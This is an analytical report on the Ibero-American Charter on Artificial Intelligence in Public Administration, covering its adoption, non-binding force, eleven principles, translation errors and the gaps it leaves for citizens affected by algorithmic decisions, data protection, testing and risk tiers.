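# The Ibero-American Charter on Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration: principles and provisions

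## What the charter is, who adopted it and how far it binds

The Ibero-American Charter on Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration is a set of non-binding guidelines for governments that use artificial intelligence (AI) or promote it in the rest of society. The Latin American Centre for Development Administration (CLAD, its Spanish initials) approved it in November 2023. CLAD is an intergovernmental body for the reform of public administration, with its seat in Caracas (Campos Ríos, *Inteligência artificial e políticas públicas na América Latina e no Caribe*, 2025). Most of its 23 member states are Latin American, but Spain, Portugal and Andorra also belong, which is why the charter is called "Ibero-American".

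The Spanish text, CLAD's *Carta Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial en la Administración Pública*, is 32 pages long. It sets out eleven principles, a three-level risk scheme and a long list of institutions and skills that states should build. The charter is soft law, meaning guidance that states agree on and ask one another to follow, without a legal duty to do so.

### Adoption

AI had been on CLAD's agenda since 2019, when its congress in Buenos Aires first mentioned the technology's opportunities for the region's public sector. The vote on the charter took place on 20 November 2023, at a meeting of CLAD's governing council in Varadero, Cuba. *Inteligencia Artificial en el Sector Público latinoamericano* (Criado, 2024), the fullest published account of the charter's origins, gives this date and place. J. Ignacio Criado, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, is not a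 detached observer, because he surveyed national officials together with CLAD during the drafting.

The council's members represent the member states, so governments had already voted on the charter. Four days later, delegates at CLAD's congress in Havana approved a closing statement, the *Declaración de La Habana* (2023), which records that the council's vote was unanimous and calls the charter a "qualitative leap". Two of its sixteen conclusions concern the charter directly. Another holds that public bodies should test algorithms beforehand, control their development and evaluate the results. The declaration gives the charter political support but adds no obligations.

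According to the charter's preamble, the Ibero-American conference of ministers of public administration "will adopt" the text "at its next meeting" and recommend it to CLAD's members. This was a realistic plan, because the ministers' 19th conference had approved an earlier CLAD charter, the *Carta Iberoamericana de Innovación en la Gestión Pública* (2020), on innovation in public management, on 8 October 2020. The last conference with a traceable declaration, SEGIB's *Declaración* (2022), is the 20th, which met in Santo Domingo on 25 May 2022, eighteen months before the charter existed. (SEGIB is the Ibero-American General Secretariat, the permanent office behind the region's summits.) No record has come to light of a 21st conference, or of ministers adopting the charter. They may have adopted it without leaving much trace, but until a record turns up, the charter's standing rests on the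 council's vote.

The charter is easy to confuse with a charter of digital rights from the same year, SEGIB's *Carta Iberoamericana de Principios y Derechos en los Entornos Digitales* (2023). Heads of state and government adopted the digital rights charter in Santo Domingo on 25 March 2023, which gives it more political weight, but it has much less to do with AI. Its ten sections run from connectivity to the protection of children online. AI appears only in the ninth, alongside neurotechnology and quantum computing, and not in the section on digital public administration.

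The digital rights charter is also expressly non-binding, but its signatories provided for its revision and asked SEGIB to follow it up. The next summit's action programme, SEGIB's *Programa de Acción*, notes progress in carrying it out. CLAD's charter has no review clause and names no body to follow it up.

Ibero-American governments launched a newer, separate agreement, an alliance on AI, on 3 November 2026, according to La Prensa's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). The alliance aims to create a common regional agenda and strengthen digital and cultural sovereignty, according to Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026), and the governments sent the agreement to the thirtieth summit of heads of state for adoption.

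### Models, language versions and chapters

The preamble names the sources CLAD drew on. From the United Nations system, CLAD used the International Telecommunication Union's case for AI as a means to the Sustainable Development Goals and the recommendations on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in November 2021. It also drew on the 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a recommendation of the OECD Council. It took the European Union's idea of "trustworthy" AI, with people and their privacy at the centre, from a European Commission white paper. The preamble contrasts the European approach with unnamed "other models" that have "a complex relationship" with privacy.

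CLAD claims that the charter adds applied guidance for governments. Criado also argues that some of its principles go beyond those of the OECD and UNESCO.

The OECD reference is also a reason to read the charter in Spanish, because the English version replaces it with a reference to an EU document. CLAD has published the charter in Spanish (November 2023), English (March 2024) and Portuguese (in a file dated July 2024). The Spanish preamble cites the "Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence", where the Council is the OECD's governing body. In the English version, *Ibero American Charter on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Service*, the same sentence cites the "Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act", which is the negotiating position of the EU's member states on a binding law. The Portuguese version, *Carta Ibero-Americana de Inteligência Artificial na Administração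 Pública*, keeps the OECD recommendation. A reader of the English alone would conclude that CLAD had taken a draft European statute as one of its models, when it had cited another piece of soft law. This report therefore relies on the Spanish text and translates the provisions below from it.

The charter has five chapters. The first states its aims and scope. The second defines AI, describes its stages of development, and lists eight benefits and eleven challenges. The third contains the principles. The fourth gives CLAD's recommendations to governments on national strategies and legislation, public policies and services, and relations with people. The fifth is a governance framework, with sections on data management, cybersecurity, risk levels, registers and audits, test environments, organisation and staff.

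The eleven principles, with the letters they carry in the charter, are:

- (a) human autonomy
- (b) transparency, traceability and explainability
- (c) accountability, responsibility and auditability
- (d) security and technical robustness
- (e) reliability, precision and reproducibility
- (f) trust, proportionality and prevention of harm
- (g) privacy and protection of personal data
- (h) data quality and integrity
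- (i) equity, inclusiveness and non-discrimination
- (j) centrality of people, public value and social responsibility
- (k) sustainability and environmental protection

Explainability means being able to tell a person in understandable words how a system reached its result. Traceability means having a record of data and steps from which somebody can later reconstruct that result. CLAD states that human rights are the foundation of all eleven principles, and it adds an ethical dimension as a general principle that applies to them all.

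### What counts as AI, and whose

CLAD defines AI as a "special and disruptive" type of information and communication technology that works with data and algorithms. Under this definition, AI can generate capacities and learning "considered autonomous and/or intelligent", and it performs tasks that people usually think of as human, in areas such as perception, reasoning and action, to meet given objectives.

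The definition is broad and its limits are unclear. A program that calculates a housing benefit from fixed rules uses data and an algorithm to do what a clerk used to do, but it learns nothing, and people may disagree about whether it is "intelligent". Later chapters mostly use the terms "algorithms" and "algorithmic systems", the charter's general name for software that predicts, recommends or decides from data. Under that wording, the charter's safeguards seem more likely to apply to the benefit calculator. CLAD left the definitions of "algorithm" and "automated decision" to a conceptual annex, so a ministry deciding which of its programs the charter covers will not find the answer in the main chapters.

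The distinction between AI "in" and AI "from" the public administration is more useful. Both involve the same instruments (rules, funding, training and knowledge) but differ in whom they target. AI "in" the administration covers government action on its own agencies, staff and structures, as when a tax office acquires a model to detect fraud and trains its inspectors to use it. AI "from" the administration covers government action directed at everyone else, such as a grant for farms that adopt crop-monitoring software or a law on how private employers may screen applicants. The charter is mainly about the first, though several principles expressly cover both. Criado values the distinction because many national policies concentrate on AI in the wider economy and neglect the state as a user. A country with an AI strategy could therefore still have no rules for the systems in its own welfare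 offices.

The scope clause covers national, regional and municipal governments, each "according to its own" legal order and practices. CLAD singles out the smallest administrations, those with the fewest resources and the closest contact with citizens. It is less clear whether the charter covers courts. The scope clause mentions only governments, but one of the charter's aims refers to "all the organs and institutions of the State", and the fourth chapter includes court judgments among its examples of decisions based on algorithms. The drafters most likely wanted the principles to apply to courts and did not adjust the scope clause to match.

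The second chapter also sorts AI into four stages of maturity:

- **Internet AI** consists of recommendation systems on digital platforms, which learn a person's preferences and select content accordingly. Organisations change little at this stage.
- **Business AI** searches the databases that organisations have accumulated, in order to predict behaviour in areas such as health, education or security. CLAD also puts the generation of text, images and video here.
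- **Perception AI** extends to the physical world through sensors, smart devices and neurotechnologies (devices that interact with the brain or nervous system). It includes devices in the human body, and CLAD considered it very incipient in 2023.
- **Autonomous AI** would consist of robots and machines with capacities independent of human beings, able to perceive, decide, create or even feel. CLAD presented this as a hypothetical scenario and linked it to the "singularity" of machines.

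The order is hard to defend. Autonomy comes last, after sensors and implants, but a program with access to a computer system can act on its own without either. CLAD also labels the first two stages "weak AI" and the last two "strong AI", so a network of traffic sensors would count as strong AI. The term usually means a machine with general, human-level intelligence or a real mind.

Still, the scheme explains some provisions that look odd in a text about public offices, including repeated references to neurotechnology. CLAD wants controls on neurotechnology devices, an analysis of the consequences of expanding people's mental and physical capacities (it uses the word "transhumanism"), and special attention to the devices in cybersecurity, because the potential harm to people is greater and more direct. It also asks governments to plan carefully before they use robots in personal care, public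 security or defence.

The charter's provisions on autonomous machines are in tension. The second chapter states that every stage, including the autonomous one, brings opportunities that the public sector should explore. The fourth requires that humans supervise AI systems "instead of their being completely autonomous". These provisions are consistent only if governments may explore autonomous machines without ever letting them run unsupervised, which the charter does not state explicitly.

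### Legal force

The preamble determines how far the charter binds. Ministers are to recommend that member states apply it "voluntarily and resolutely", taking the necessary measures, including legislation, in line with their own constitutional and administrative practices. The chapter on principles likewise opens by affirming respect for each country's particularities and for national sovereignty. Under the charter, countries "can" take joint action.

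The charter also sets no deadline for states to have a strategy, a register or an audit body. It does not require them to report on what they have done, and it provides no committee to receive complaints. If a municipal scoring system wrongly refused a family a subsidy in a country whose government voted for the charter, the family could not take the case to CLAD. It could use only the appeals available under national law. A lawyer might cite the charter in such an appeal as evidence of good practice but could not base a claim on it alone.

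Many of the individual provisions nonetheless read like statute. The Spanish future tense, as in *garantizarán* ("shall guarantee"), is the ordinary way to write a command in a legal text, and the third chapter is full of it. In the governance chapter, where the same concerns return as concrete measures, the verbs are often weaker:

| Subject | Principles (chapter 3) | Governance framework (chapter 5) |
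|---|---|---|
| Supervisory bodies | Member states "shall create" them, "where appropriate" | The charter "proposes the need" for a national authority |
| Foreseeing harm | States "must establish" mechanisms | The charter "promotes" the rating of risks |
| Validation and testing | Reliability: "shall guarantee", through validation | The charter "encourages" trials |
| Ethical impact assessments | States "must establish" instruments for them | States "shall consider" them |
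| Abuse and violations of rights | Public authorities "shall guarantee" against improper uses | The charter "invites" national laws to protect human rights |

The charter mostly uses firm verbs for results and soft ones for the bodies and procedures that would produce them. One exception is the provision in the fifth chapter that administrations "shall establish" units responsible for data quality. Anyone who hopes to rely on the charter would be better served by firm wording on the bodies and procedures, because a guarantee of reliability is worth little without an institution that tests for it, and CLAD only proposes that institution.

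The voluntary clause in the preamble applies to every chapter, including provisions with firm verbs. "Shall guarantee" therefore sets out what applying the charter would involve for a state that has chosen to apply it, and places no duty on a state that has not. The firm verbs may still show what the governments really agreed on, and the soft ones may be there only to leave room for different administrative systems, since a federal state and a small unitary one will not build the same audit office.

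CLAD describes the measures in the charter's fifth chapter as "directly applicable", and the Havana Declaration repeats the phrase. This could mislead lawyers in particular, because in European Union law the phrase describes a rule that binds without any further national act. Here it can only mean that the measures are practical enough for an administration to start using, if it decides to.

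## What a person is owed when an algorithm helps decide

The charter protects individuals through four of its principles, on human autonomy (a), transparency (b), equity (i) and the centrality of people (j), and through section 4.3, on AI "for people". It has no separate list of individual rights.

Suppose a country has decided to apply the charter in full, and a mother of two there applies to her municipality for a rent subsidy. A model checks her application against tax, employment and address records and recommends refusal because the records list a second adult with a salary in her flat. He moved out a year ago, but an official accepts the recommendation and sends her a refusal letter.

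### Notice

Principle b makes four commitments to the individual. The most firmly worded is that administrations are to *guarantee* that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Administrations are also to *promote* people's understanding of these systems, *facilitate* knowledge of the results, and *permit* appeals.

However, the guarantee covers only people who "interact" with a system. That wording suits a chatbot, where the municipality must tell anyone who types a question into its website that no person is answering. The mother, though, only filled in a form, and the municipality ran the model on her file afterwards. One could argue that she interacted with it indirectly, and the purpose of the clause supports that reading, but a municipality that preferred to say nothing could rely on the literal wording.

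Cases like hers are common in welfare. *Transparencia de la inteligencia artificial en la administración pública* (Finol Romero and Esis Villarroel, 2024) mentions SyRI, a Dutch system that analysed the risk of welfare fraud at 12,000 addresses in a disadvantaged neighbourhood. The state used SyRI on the residents, who were not users themselves. National law would therefore have to extend the duty of notice to everyone whose case a system scores or ranks, and specify when notice must be given. A notice on the application form would let the mother check her address record before the model uses it, while a notice in the refusal letter would come too late.

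The charter also gives her no right to be heard before the refusal. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives that right to people dealing with EU institutions. Schiavi (2026), in *Buena administración en la era de la inteligencia artificial*, quotes it as part of "good administration", a doctrine under which authorities owe people fair procedure and reasons as well as efficient service. He reads the AI charter's transparency principle as expressing the same doctrine, and notes that an earlier CLAD charter, from 2013, called good administration a principle, an obligation and a fundamental right.

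This reading is attractive but charitable. The Charter does not include good administration among its eleven principles. It comes closest in the introduction to the third chapter, which mentions in passing a right "to have good governments and public administrations". A country that wants the mother to have a hearing should require one in its procedural law.

### Explanation

Section 4.3 requires administrations to explain their algorithm-based decisions, and the consequences, simply enough for any person to understand. CLAD's first example is eligibility for government aid. The section covers the administration's decisions "based on algorithms", so it still applies to the mother's case even though the official signed the decision.

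A simple explanation can still be useless. "Your household income is above the limit" agrees with the records, but it doesn't tell her what to contest. She needs to know that the model counted a second salary, and which register it came from. Principle b comes closer to requiring this because it calls for information that is traceable as well as easy to understand, and a traceable explanation would let her find the outdated address. The governance chapter adds that citizens will be able to learn the *motivaciones* of algorithmic decisions. Spanish-speaking lawyers use the singular, *motivación*, for the statement of reasons that an administrative act must contain.

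National law would have to specify what the explanation must include: the data and their origin, the factors that weighed most, what the model recommended, and whether the official considered anything else. It would also need to set a deadline and say what happens if no explanation is given, including whether a refusal without one is void.

The charter has no rule on suppliers' trade secrets, which have prevented explanations elsewhere. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, although the judge had used a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings were a trade secret. Finol Romero and Esis Villarroel treat the case as a warning about letting probabilistic models with closed code influence decisions about people's liberty. A municipality that buys a model on similar terms may be unable to tell the mother much, even if it wants to.

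Comparative legal research suggests that rules of this kind share a weakness. The same two scholars compared the EU's ethics guidelines for AI with the OECD's principles and UNESCO's recommendation, and found that all three call for explainability, auditability and traceability. But they conclude that the debate has concentrated on technical matters and neglected a person's right to an explanation. A system can be explainable without anyone having the right to demand an explanation from it or its operators. For example, a ministry could publish thorough documentation of its model but give a refused applicant no one to ask about the decision.

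Their study does not cover CLAD's AI charter, though it cites two older CLAD charters on electronic and open government, and they describe their sample as non-representative. Applying their conclusion to the AI charter is therefore an inference. It is a fair one because principle b only instructs administrations and does not name an office that must answer an individual's request.

Finol Romero and Esis Villarroel propose five principles for future legislation: data ethics, a focus on human beings, transparency and explainability, security and protection, and responsibility and accountability. For transparency, they want states to publish impact assessments and sanctions and to keep open repositories of algorithms. They also want people to know how an automated decision can be checked and who has access to the data, which is closer to what the mother needs. They concede that legislatures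 are not obliged to follow such standards.

In Chile, where both scholars teach, the legislature has mostly not done so yet. According to Guerra's *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno* (2026), the state relies more on official letters, codes of ethics and recommendations than on systematic legislation. A Chilean applicant in the mother's position would have to argue largely from general administrative law. So the gaps the charter leaves to national law may stay open for some time.

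### Appeal

The Spanish text contains two provisions on appeal that are missing from the English version. Principle b provides that administrations will let people appeal a system's "potential effects". Section 4.3 requires decisions based on algorithms to be *siempre recurribles* (always open to appeal).

| Provision | Spanish | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal, principle b | "se permitirá apelar sus potenciales efectos" | "make use of AI potential effects" | keeps the appeal ("recurso") |
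| Appeal, section 4.3 | "siempre recurribles" | nothing; the sentence ends after the duty to explain | "passíveis de recurso" (open to appeal), without "always" |
| Objection, principle i | "la voluntad de oponerse" | "the possibility of challenging the decisions" | "possibilidade de se oporem" (possibility of opposing) |

The first loss probably began with the verb *apelar*, which means to appeal a decision, while *apelar a* means to resort to something. The translator seems to have understood the second. The slip is easy to make even in Spanish. Schiavi first gives the clause in the charter's wording, from a draft of August 2023, but adds the preposition when he restates it in his own words. The word *recurribles* in section 4.3 has no double meaning, so the Spanish text as a whole makes clear that CLAD meant an appeal. A reader of the English text can still find a possibility of challenge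 in principle i, but would not learn that appeal belongs to transparency or that it must always be available.

Under the Spanish text, the mother can appeal, but national law determines who hears the case. The charter does not require a human reviewer, and an office that ran her file through the same model with the same address record would get the same answer. National law also determines how long she has to appeal, whether she or the municipality must prove its case about the record, and whether she receives any money in the meantime.

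The word "always" is also hard to apply to some of the examples in section 4.3, which include medical diagnoses, court judgments, police patrol zones and the study of tax-fraud patterns. It is clear who can appeal a refused subsidy, but less clear who can appeal a patrol zone. A resident who thinks an algorithm sends too many police to her street would need a rule on who may complain. The phrase "potential effects" in principle b might help her, since it seems to allow a challenge before any harm occurs. But administrative law usually requires a decision to appeal against, and it is hard to say how much CLAD intended to change that.

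Section 4.3 provides for explanation and appeal as means to public trust. It requires that algorithmic systems always seek to inspire confidence and that, "for this", administrations explain decisions and keep them open to appeal. That is a reasonable argument to put to a government, but a weak basis for an individual's claim. The mother's claim to have her file corrected should not depend on whether the correction improves the municipality's reputation.

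### Objection

Principle i also requires public authorities to guarantee *la voluntad de oponerse a las decisiones adoptadas por sistemas algorítmicos*, literally "the will to oppose decisions adopted by algorithmic systems". Since a state cannot guarantee anybody's will, the drafters must have meant a possibility or a right, and the English and Portuguese translators both wrote "possibility". Opposing a decision in this sense may or may not be different from appealing it.

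On one reading, the clause gives people a right to refuse automation, so the mother could tell the municipality at the outset that she wants a person to handle her application. *Oponerse* is the usual term in data-protection law for objecting to the use of one's data, and Finol Romero and Esis Villarroel list the right to object separately from the right to appeal and the right to a decision that is not purely automated. This reading would also avoid making the clause redundant, since the right to appeal already appears elsewhere.

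The other reading, which the wording favours, is a right to contest a result. The past participle *adoptadas* points to decisions already taken, and the same sentence goes on to mention compensation for damage, which also comes after a decision. CLAD (2024) kept the participle in Portuguese ("decisões adotadas"). The risk scheme also gives this reading some support, because it mentions a free choice about whether to keep using a system only for low-risk systems, such as content recommendations. Public benefits fall in the high-risk group, and a person who needs a rent subsidy cannot simply stop dealing with the office that pays it.

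Either way, the clause may not cover the mother's case. It applies to decisions adopted *by* algorithmic systems, and here an official adopted the decision on a system's recommendation. A municipality could argue that there is no algorithmic decision to object to. National law could close this gap by covering any decision in which a system's output played a substantial part. To include a right to refuse automation, the law has to state that right explicitly and provide the staff to honour it.

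### Compensation

The Charter's wording on compensation is broader. Principle i covers damage from improper "predictions, recommendations or decisions", so it applies even when an official signs the final decision. Principle f separately calls for means to repair or compensate for unwanted consequences.

Suppose the mother wins her appeal after five months, but her landlord evicted her in the fourth. Back payment would replace the lost subsidy but not compensate her for losing the flat. For that, she would have to show that the refusal caused the eviction and that somebody is liable. The municipality might blame the address register, the keeper of the register might reply that she should have reported the change, and the supplier would say that its model worked as designed. The charter does not divide responsibility among them. A national liability rule could let her claim the full amount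 from the municipality, which could then recover the others' shares from them. This seems to be the only arrangement that someone in her position could use.

The word "improper" (*indebidas*) also needs a definition, because even a carefully built model will be wrong about some people. If a recommendation is improper only when somebody was negligent, people harmed by other errors bear the loss themselves, even though the system saves the state money. If every harmful error counts, the state bears the loss. The English version uses "unwise", which suggests poor judgement and would lead a reader towards the narrower definition.

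### Is there a right to a human decision?

There is not, at least not an express one. This is surprising in a text whose first principle is human autonomy.

Principle a has two parts. The first guarantees that "users" keep control, at all times, over the data, the context of their use, and the ability to change both. This is difficult to apply literally to a benefit, because an applicant with full control over the data could delete her salary. If "users" are the officials who work with the system, the clause makes more sense but no longer protects the applicant. The workable version is a right to see and correct one's records, as in data-protection law, and it would have solved the mother's problem.

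The second part concerns the design of AI systems, which should strengthen human capacities and people's independence from third parties, "including machines", and leave the widest possible margin for human choice. A lawyer could try to derive a right to a human decision from that phrase, but the text is short and the argument would need many further steps.

Section 4.1 of the charter lists human supervision among the things that national laws should secure, but supervising a system is different from deciding a case. An engineer who reviews the model's error rate every month supervises it without ever seeing an individual's file. An official's signature does not prove that a person weighed the case, either. An official who approves two hundred recommendations a day has perhaps two minutes for each, and the charter does not require that he have the time, information or authority to disagree.

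Firmer models were available. Finol Romero and Esis Villarroel find human involvement in all three sets of standards they compare. The EU guidelines include human oversight, the OECD asks for safeguards that allow human intervention where necessary, and UNESCO lists "human oversight and determination" as a separate principle. They also cite the EU's data-protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Even that right might not help the mother, because an official took part in the decision, but it would at least stop the municipality from removing him from it.

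By contrast, Section 4.2 lists the automation of administrative processes and decisions first among the ways AI can change public services. CLAD presents this as an opportunity that will bring machine-to-machine coordination and lower the costs "derived from human action". It attaches no specific condition to this automation, but it adds a more general one later in the section, that countries should choose their priority areas partly by their capacity to comply with the principles.

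So a finance ministry and a welfare lawyer could each find support in the same chapter. The two sections are compatible if machines prepare cases and people decide them, or if machines grant subsidies and people handle every refusal. The second arrangement would save a lot of work and still give the mother a human decision. The charter requires neither, so a country that wants one of them must adopt it on its own.

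### Discrimination, access and participation

Under principle j of the Charter, public authorities "shall guarantee" that no biases enter AI systems, and section 4.3 calls for eliminating biases. The rest of principle j contains little that an individual could use. It places people at the centre of the design and use of AI and aims to maximize "public value", a public management term for what a community gains from its institutions.

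No one can guarantee that a model is free of bias, partly because people disagree about what counts as bias. Bias can come from the data. If inspectors have always checked poor districts more often, the files will contain more irregularities from those districts, and a model trained on them will recommend more refusals there. The charter contains no test for detecting such bias, but principle i, which calls for an "egalitarian distribution of risks and benefits", offers a starting point.

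A model might screen 1,000 eligible applicants from a city and 200 from a rural indigenous district, wrongly refusing 2 per cent of the first group (20 people) and 15 per cent of the second (30 people). The overall error rate would be about 4 per cent, which may satisfy the ministry, but an eligible rural applicant would run more than seven times the risk of a wrongful refusal. An equal distribution of risks, on any meaningful reading, must rule this out. An applicant cannot see the pattern from her own refusal letter, so national law would have to make agencies publish error rates by group, or put the burden of proof on them once somebody shows a suspicious difference.

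The language versions differ here too. The Spanish introduction to the principles names human dignity, individual freedom, equality and non-discrimination among their foundations. CLAD's Portuguese version omits all four, though it keeps principle i itself. The English version replaces "universal design" with "global design", which does not convey the established term's meaning of making things usable by as many people as possible from the start, including people with disabilities. Administrations are to promote universal design with special attention to disability and to disadvantages that come from poverty, gender, age, ethnicity or culture.

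To help people without digital skills, section 4.3 says that anyone who deals with an administration online should have "direct assistance", so that they do not run into the limits of automated systems. The section does not make clear whether the assistant must be human. The sentence follows a passage praising chatbots for relieving staff at busy times, so a ministry could claim that a chatbot counts as direct assistance. That would be a poor reading, since the stated purpose is to avoid the limits of such systems, but a national rule that guarantees a counter or a telephone line would prevent the argument. The rule should also protect people who apply on paper from longer waits.

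Finally, the Charter gives the people affected a say in the systems. Principle i promises everyone the chance to take part throughout a system's life cycle, and section 4.3 guarantees this to interested groups and users from design to evaluation. The suggested methods include surveys, focus groups and online petitions. (The English version mistranslates the spaces for e-petitions as "spaced repetition".) CLAD adds that the participants must be diverse enough to represent the community.

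This could have helped the mother more than any appeal. A few people who had already lost a subsidy over an outdated address would have told the designers that the register is slow to record changes in people's lives, and the municipality could have had the model flag such cases for a telephone call. But a survey of satisfied website users would also count as participation, and the charter does not oblige an agency to reply to what people tell it or to change the system.

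## Data protection, testing and the three risk levels

The mother lost her rent subsidy because her address record was already out of date when the municipality's model used it. Much of the charter covers the period before a system is in use, when an administration gathers data, builds or buys the system and decides whether to release it. Three examples make the provisions easier to follow: a tax office's chatbot that answers questions about returns, a hospital tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and police cameras that recognise the faces of passers-by in real time.

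### Access to personal data

Under principle g, administrations must respect their country's data-protection law and guarantee that algorithmic systems do not violate privacy. Under the same principle, protocols should identify who accesses personal data, in what circumstances, how and for what purpose. A hospital's protocol, for example, might let a nurse open a patient's record during the visit, let engineers train a model on records without names, and deny the billing department access.

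A protocol of this kind records purposes but does not limit them. The Charter sets no retention period, and principle g relies on national law, so a country with a weak law can follow the principle and still protect patients badly. The Charter also identifies one newer danger, the growing supply of personal data from "uncontrolled" social contexts (presumably social media), but sets no rule for it.

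The Ibero-American Data Protection Network (RIPD in Spanish) has since unanimously approved standards on these points for companies and administrations that use personal data in AI systems, according to the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) in *La Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos aprueba unos Estándares internacionales pioneros* (2026). The agency, which runs the network's permanent secretariat, announced the standards on 12 November 2026.

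The standards cover data that a system infers. If the triage tool infers from a woman's visits and prescriptions that she is pregnant, it creates health data that nobody collected, and a protocol about access to existing records may not cover it. Under the standards, public availability does not by itself authorise anyone to train AI on personal data, so the police could not use residents' profile photos to train their cameras merely because the photos are online. People must be able to find out whether an AI system has used their data and, where a decision is automated, to contest its conclusions and demand real human intervention, which the charter does not expressly grant.

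AEPD calls the standards pioneering, but it is the network's secretariat and so not a neutral judge, and the network cannot legislate. Still, the standards are more specific than principle g. The network had already revised its general privacy standards, RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos de los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2026), in May. That revision added material on automated decisions, bias and data quality, according to LegalToday's *La Red Iberoamericana actualiza el marco común de privacidad* (2026). For a legislator implementing principle g, the network's two texts are a better starting point than the charter.

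### Data quality

Principle h requires mechanisms that keep "biased, incorrect or non-representative" data out of public systems. These faults need different remedies. A city hospital's records can be accurate and still represent rural patients badly, because people who live hours from a hospital may arrive sicker. Accurate records can also reflect past bias, as with the inspection files from poor districts, and checking for typing errors will not reveal it.

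CLAD also expects the staff who handle the data to trace its sources, update it periodically and use different data sets for training, validation and testing. Engineers fit the model to the training data, adjust its settings with the validation data, and keep the test data aside for an independent check before release. This separation matters because if the hospital tested its tool on the patients it had trained on, the tool could score well by having memorised their data.

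Section 5.1 assigns data quality to dedicated units and suggests names for them, such as "Data Office". Its wording is firm only about creating the units, and it says they "could" write guides, validate training data and issue quality certificates. The charter does not empower a data office to stop a system whose data fail the check, so a country setting one up would have to decide whether to give it that power.

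The charter's principles of privacy and data quality can also conflict, and it provides no way to reconcile them. To find out whether the triage tool underrates indigenous patients, the hospital has to know which patients are indigenous, but a cautious hospital avoids collecting that information.

EU lawmakers addressed this conflict in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act, the Union's binding law on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets more organisations, including those that only use a system, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. One of its examples is a scoring tool for permit applications. Organisations may process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They may not pass the data on and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. CLAD's members could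 copy these rules into their own laws with few changes.

### Security, reliability and harm

Principle d states that unauthorised third parties must not be able to manipulate a system, and that a system must not compromise its training data. Someone might, for example, trick the chatbot into giving taxpayers false instructions, or a model trained on actual tax files might repeat parts of them to strangers. The principle also requires administrations to avoid "any unforeseen harm", which is impossible because nobody can take specific precautions against harm they have not foreseen. Later, the Charter sets a workable requirement for administrations whose systems keep learning after release. They must recognise that unpredictable situations will arise and prepare for them.

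That passage is hard to reconcile with principle e, which requires a system to give the same results when the same conditions recur. A triage tool that learns from every patient may rank two identical cases differently in March and in June. The hospital can satisfy both principles if it counts the model's version as one of the "conditions", freezes each version and keeps a copy. The requirement is harder for a chatbot to meet, because language models often word the same answer differently each time and sometimes change its substance. A tax office could reasonably accept different wording as long as its chatbot gives the same correct deadline every time.

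The best idea in principle e is CLAD's call for systems to estimate the probability of error where their reliability is in question, so that administrations can prevent the mistakes that would hurt people most. Suppose a triage tool assesses 1,000 emergency patients, 50 of whom need a doctor at once. If it flags only patients with more than a 50 per cent estimated chance of being urgent, it might miss 15 of the 50 and flag 20 others needlessly. That makes 35 errors, or 96.5 per cent accuracy. If it flags everyone with at least a 10 per cent chance, it might miss 3 and flag 170 needlessly, and accuracy falls to 82.7 per cent. The second setting makes about five times as many errors but is much safer, provided the nurses can cope with the extra patients. A hospital following this principle would therefore check which errors a tool makes, as well as its overall accuracy, before buying it.

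Principle f requires systems to serve legitimate purposes and be proportionate to the context of their use. Finding a lost child and fining people who cross on a red light are both legitimate purposes for a street camera, but few people would think the second justifies scanning every face. The charter gives police no method for weighing this. Courts that apply proportionality usually ask whether a less intrusive method would work as well, and a national law could require a written answer to that question. Principle f also calls for mechanisms to foresee possible harm to people, rights or the environment.

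Principle k addresses environmental harm by promoting renewable energy, reusable devices and "green algorithms". Its aims extend to respect for all forms of life on the planet, but it offers few means of achieving them. CLAD sets no measure of energy or water use, so nobody could show whether a ministry had complied. The tax office could still act on the principle by asking bidders how much energy each answer uses and choosing a small model if it answers routine questions well enough.

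### Assessment and trials before release

The charter's main instrument for foreseeing harm is the ethical impact assessment, which examines a system's likely effects on human rights and freedoms. The introduction to the principles requires states to create rules for these assessments in order to anticipate risks and avoid unwanted consequences. Section 5.4 adds social, economic, environmental and gender assessments as things to consider. These provisions don't specify who carries out the assessment, whether the public may read it, or what happens if the result is bad. Police could arguably comply by assessing their own cameras, keeping the assessment private and installing the cameras even if the result was bad.

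Section 5.5 calls for trials before a system goes into operation, starting as early as possible. They should cover the data sources, the underlying models and the environment, and include people as representative as possible of those the system will affect. The hospital could run the triage tool alongside the nurses for three months without letting its rankings influence treatment, then compare the rankings with what happened to the patients. The charter sets no pass mark, so the hospital would need to set one beforehand, such as missing no more emergencies than the nurses do in any group of patients. Otherwise, after three months of work and expense, people can be tempted to accept almost any result.

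The same section recommends sandboxes, which are supervised test environments where authorities relax some rules. They let an agency try something new without first rewriting its procedures. But the charter does not list any rules that must stay in force, limit how long a sandbox may last or require the consent of the people in it. Section 5.5 also does not exclude the most dangerous systems, so a city might test live facial recognition on its residents under relaxed privacy rules and cite the charter as justification.

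The AI Act is stricter here. In the amended text, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a sandbox runs for a limited time under a plan agreed with the competent authority. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions, and it defines informed consent for participants. EU countries are behind schedule with sandboxes, and the deadline for setting up national ones has moved to August 2027, according to iason's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Simplify and Streamline Artificial Intelligence Rules*.

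### The three risk levels

How much care a system needs depends, in the charter, on its level of risk. Section 5.3 offers "at least" three levels as a guide:

| Level and label | Examples | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low ("acceptable") | Content recommendations; generators of audio or video that may be false | Accessibility, transparency and explanation; people know about the system and can decide whether to go on using it |
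| High ("acceptable/not acceptable") | Biometric identification and categorisation, critical infrastructure, health, education, employment, public services and benefits, migration, access to justice | Classification and registration; evaluation before release and throughout use |
| Extreme ("not acceptable") | Highly invasive real-time biometrics, facial recognition, cognitive manipulation, social scoring | An invitation to national legislatures to ensure that systems cannot violate human rights |

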